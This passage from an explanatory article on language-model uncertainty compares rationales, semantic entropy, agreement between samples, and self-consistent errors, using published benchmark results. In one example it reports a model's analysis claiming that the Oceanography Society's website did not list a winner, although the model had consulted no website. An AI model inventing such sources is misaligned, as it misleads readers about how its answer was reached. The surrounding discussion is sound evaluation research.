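| Cambridge | 1841 | The town, which was never a garden city |

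The model gives the right year for both real garden cities and is uncertain only about where the Howard Centre is. The three years alone could wrongly suggest that it is bad at dates. The trained model's rationale begins with the uncertainty about the location, then links each year to a town.

The entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread, can't make this distinction. For a two-step question like this one,

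H(year) = I(year; town) + H(year | town)

The first term on the right is the spread that would disappear if the model knew the town, and the second is the spread that would remain. In the invented distribution of 60, 35 and 5 responses, each town always goes with the same year, so the first term is the full 0.82 and the second is 0. If the model instead always named Letchworth but gave three different years in the same proportions, the first term would be 0 and the second 0.82. The total is the same in both cases, but the reader needs to check a different fact.

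The rationale can be this specific because each sample names a town and then gives a year for it. If the question were simply when Letchworth became a garden city, varied samples would contain different years but no underlying fact to look up.

### Disagreement without ignorance

Kirchhof and colleagues say a model might be uncertain because it doesn't know the facts or because the question is ambiguous. Both reasons apply to some extent to their question about France's main city. One sampled answer calls Marseille one of the country's most popular and vibrant cities, which is reasonable if "main" doesn't mean "capital". The model could remove this disagreement between answers by asking the user what "main" means, but not by knowing more.

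The answers to some questions also change over time. Xu and colleagues illustrate SaySelf with an invented example in which a model is asked to name the younger son of the current US president. Of 100 samples, 80 name Joe Biden's son Hunter and 20 name Donald Trump's son Barron. The confidence is therefore 8, and the rationale describes uncertainty about who is president. That confidence made sense in 2024, but Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the majority answer is now wrong. A reader can still see from the rationale that they should check who is president.

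Sampled answers can differ even when nothing is in doubt. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped sampled answers by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other, and computed the entropy of the groups. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

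| Why the samples differ | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | Letchworth or Welwyn Garden City | Looking it up |
| The question is ambiguous | France's "main" city | Asking the user |
| The answer changes over time | The current president | Checking the date |
| The answers differ in detail | 1998 or 1 October 1998 | Nothing |

A single number can't tell the reader which of these applies. A rationale can, but it may also pick the wrong one. In a maths problem from Damani and colleagues, five friends watch 91 films between them, counting repeats. All five saw the same 5 films, three of them shared another 3, and the other two shared another 2. The number of different films is

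91 − (4 × 5) − (2 × 3) − (1 × 2) = 63

The RLCR model subtracted only the first overlap and answered 71. In its analysis, it described the sentence "Every other movie they watched was different" as open to interpretation, and it then gave a confidence of 0.6. The doubt was justified, but the explanation points to the wording of the question instead of the two missing subtractions.

### Questions with no answer

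The SQuADRUN test mentioned earlier shows whether a model's confidence falls when a question has no answer. Xu and colleagues compared the average confidence from SaySelf and six other methods:

| Method | Unanswerable | Answerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
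| Asking for a score | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Training on "sure" and "unsure" | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Training on agreement among samples | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Training on accuracy over similar questions | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

SaySelf's gap is nearly twice the next best. The third row shows that the untrained model's samples disagreed more when a question had no answer, so disagreement does carry some information about what the model does not know.

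SaySelf's advantage over simple agreement may be smaller than it looks. Its confidence was 33% lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and agreement was 35% lower. SaySelf's gap may be wider in absolute terms partly because its scores are higher overall. An AUROC for telling the two kinds of question apart would not depend on how high the scores are overall, but the paper gives only averages.

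The test also measures only the confidence. It doesn't show whether the reason for doubt given in the rationales was that the question had no answer, or something invented. The paper's description of the test also doesn't specify whether the model was given the passages that go with the questions. If it wasn't, some of the "unanswerable" questions may have had answers.

### Removing the evidence

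Damani and colleagues knew what information was missing from RLCR's training data. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. Every question had the same total number of paragraphs, so the model couldn't detect a gap by counting them.

They tested the models on 500 new questions of this mixed kind, as well as on the complete questions described earlier:

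| Model | Complete: accuracy | AUROC | Mixed: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 46.0% | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 44.4% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

RLCR's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when some questions lacked evidence. We would expect this if the model noticed the missing evidence and lowered its confidence.

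The published results pool the three groups, so they don't show how confidence changed as paragraphs disappeared, but a rough calculation gives some indication. If the test questions also divide into equal thirds and are otherwise equally hard, RLCR got about 36% right when at least one paragraph was missing. A model that gave one confidence for complete questions and a lower one for all the others would then have an AUROC of about 0.62. RLCR's 0.80 suggests that it also picked up finer differences, such as whether one paragraph was missing or two.

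The separate classifier read answers with no uncertainty analysis and did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.77. So detecting this kind of gap doesn't seem to require a rationale, although a rationale might show the reader what the gap is.

In one printed example it does. The question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the eight paragraphs describe his films without giving it. The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, and its analysis said that the text contained no direct information about his nationality. The correctness-only model answered "American" and expressed no doubt. (The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the exact-match check counts both as wrong.)

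The model can probably detect a missing fact more easily in a text than in its memory, because it can compare the question with the paragraphs it was given. In another printed example, from SimpleQA, the model had no paragraphs to check. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, it gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.25. In its analysis, it reasonably wrote that the name was not well known in the field. But it also wrote that the Oceanography Society's website didn't list the winner, although it had not consulted any website.

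These are single examples that the researchers chose to print. Because they know which paragraph they removed from each question, they could check whether every analysis names the missing fact.

### When every sample is wrong

Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that sampling can't catch every error. Their method, semantic entropy, is designed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. Semantic entropy doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently, perhaps because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

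At the time, this limitation seemed modest. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, better than the alternatives the researchers tried. They concluded that confabulations were a main category of error. The open models they tested had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old.

Later evidence suggests that consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and a set of science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors where the samples varied, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

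They then measured how well four methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets.

| Method | AUROC, varied errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
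| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. Such an error has the lowest possible entropy, so at best it ties with a correct answer that is also unanimous. If a share u of the correct answers are unanimous, the AUROC is u/2, which can't exceed 0.5 except through sampling noise.

More surprisingly, the probe detected some warning of an error in the model's internal activity even when the samples contained none. A confidence trained against the facts, as in RLCR and the second stage of SaySelf, might therefore be low even when every sample agrees. The reader would then see a confidence of, say, 0.6 with no stated doubt to explain it, and both the confidence and the explanation could be accurate. But neither team reports results for unanimous errors separately, and SaySelf's supervised data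 exclude questions that the model never got right.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same 100 TriviaQA questions. They drew three more answers to each and excluded one disputed question. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Agreement between answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude. The confidence that the models stated with their answers did much better, at 0.96 and 0.94, without special training.

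With so few errors, the true share of unanimous errors could be from about 19% to 73% for DeepSeek and 7% to 59% for Claude. Three samples are also a weak test of unanimity, because a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time will appear in all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Meyer and colleagues' careful checking of the answer key is useful, though. DeepSeek at first appeared to make 14 errors and Claude 12. Checking by hand removed five of DeepSeek's and four of Claude's, mostly because the software had rejected correct answers that were worded differently. In one case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. A model that correctly answered eight every time would appear to be unanimously wrong.

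Most self-consistent errors seem to be real and specific to one model. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain why these errors don't become rarer in larger models, since better models would keep giving the right answer and being marked wrong, but different models should then make the same "errors". Tan, Sun and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A second model could therefore help catch these errors. When the team added a probe of another model's activity, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

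### Harder questions and longer reasoning

High agreement between answers can be a poor sign of correctness on difficult questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate.

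GPQA has only four options per question, so a model can repeat a mistake more easily than it could in an open-ended answer. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from their position. Asking the mini model to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Agreement still had a positive but weak correlation with correctness in every comparison.

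Reasoning can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and measured how often two wrong answers to a question coincided. In the invented Howard Centre distribution, the wrong answers are 1903 (60 responses) and 1841 (5 responses), so two wrong answers would coincide with probability

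(60/65)² + (5/65)² = 0.86

This probability rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On open-ended questions, the models also gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning as they did without it. If the same holds for models trained with SaySelf's method, their samples would contain fewer disagreements for a rationale to describe. Some of the lost variety is harmless, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which varied answers could have changed the outcome.

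### Is the true answer among the samples?

Even when samples disagree, the right answer may not be among them. Kirchhof and colleagues checked how often different kinds of response from Qwen2.5 72B contained the true answer to items from Natural Questions, using a language model as the judge:

| Response | Contains the true answer |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 71.3% |
| One-pass summary | 72.2% |
| One-pass summary after reasoning | 74.1% |
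| Summary of real samples | 76.0% |

Summaries of real samples included the true answer in about a sixth of the cases where plain answers missed it. One-pass summaries written after reasoning achieved more than half of that gain, even though they were less faithful than plain answers by the SelfReflect score. Any response that names more possibilities is more likely to include the right one, whether or not the model would actually have given those answers.

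For the remaining 24% of questions, none of the answers in the summary of real samples is correct.
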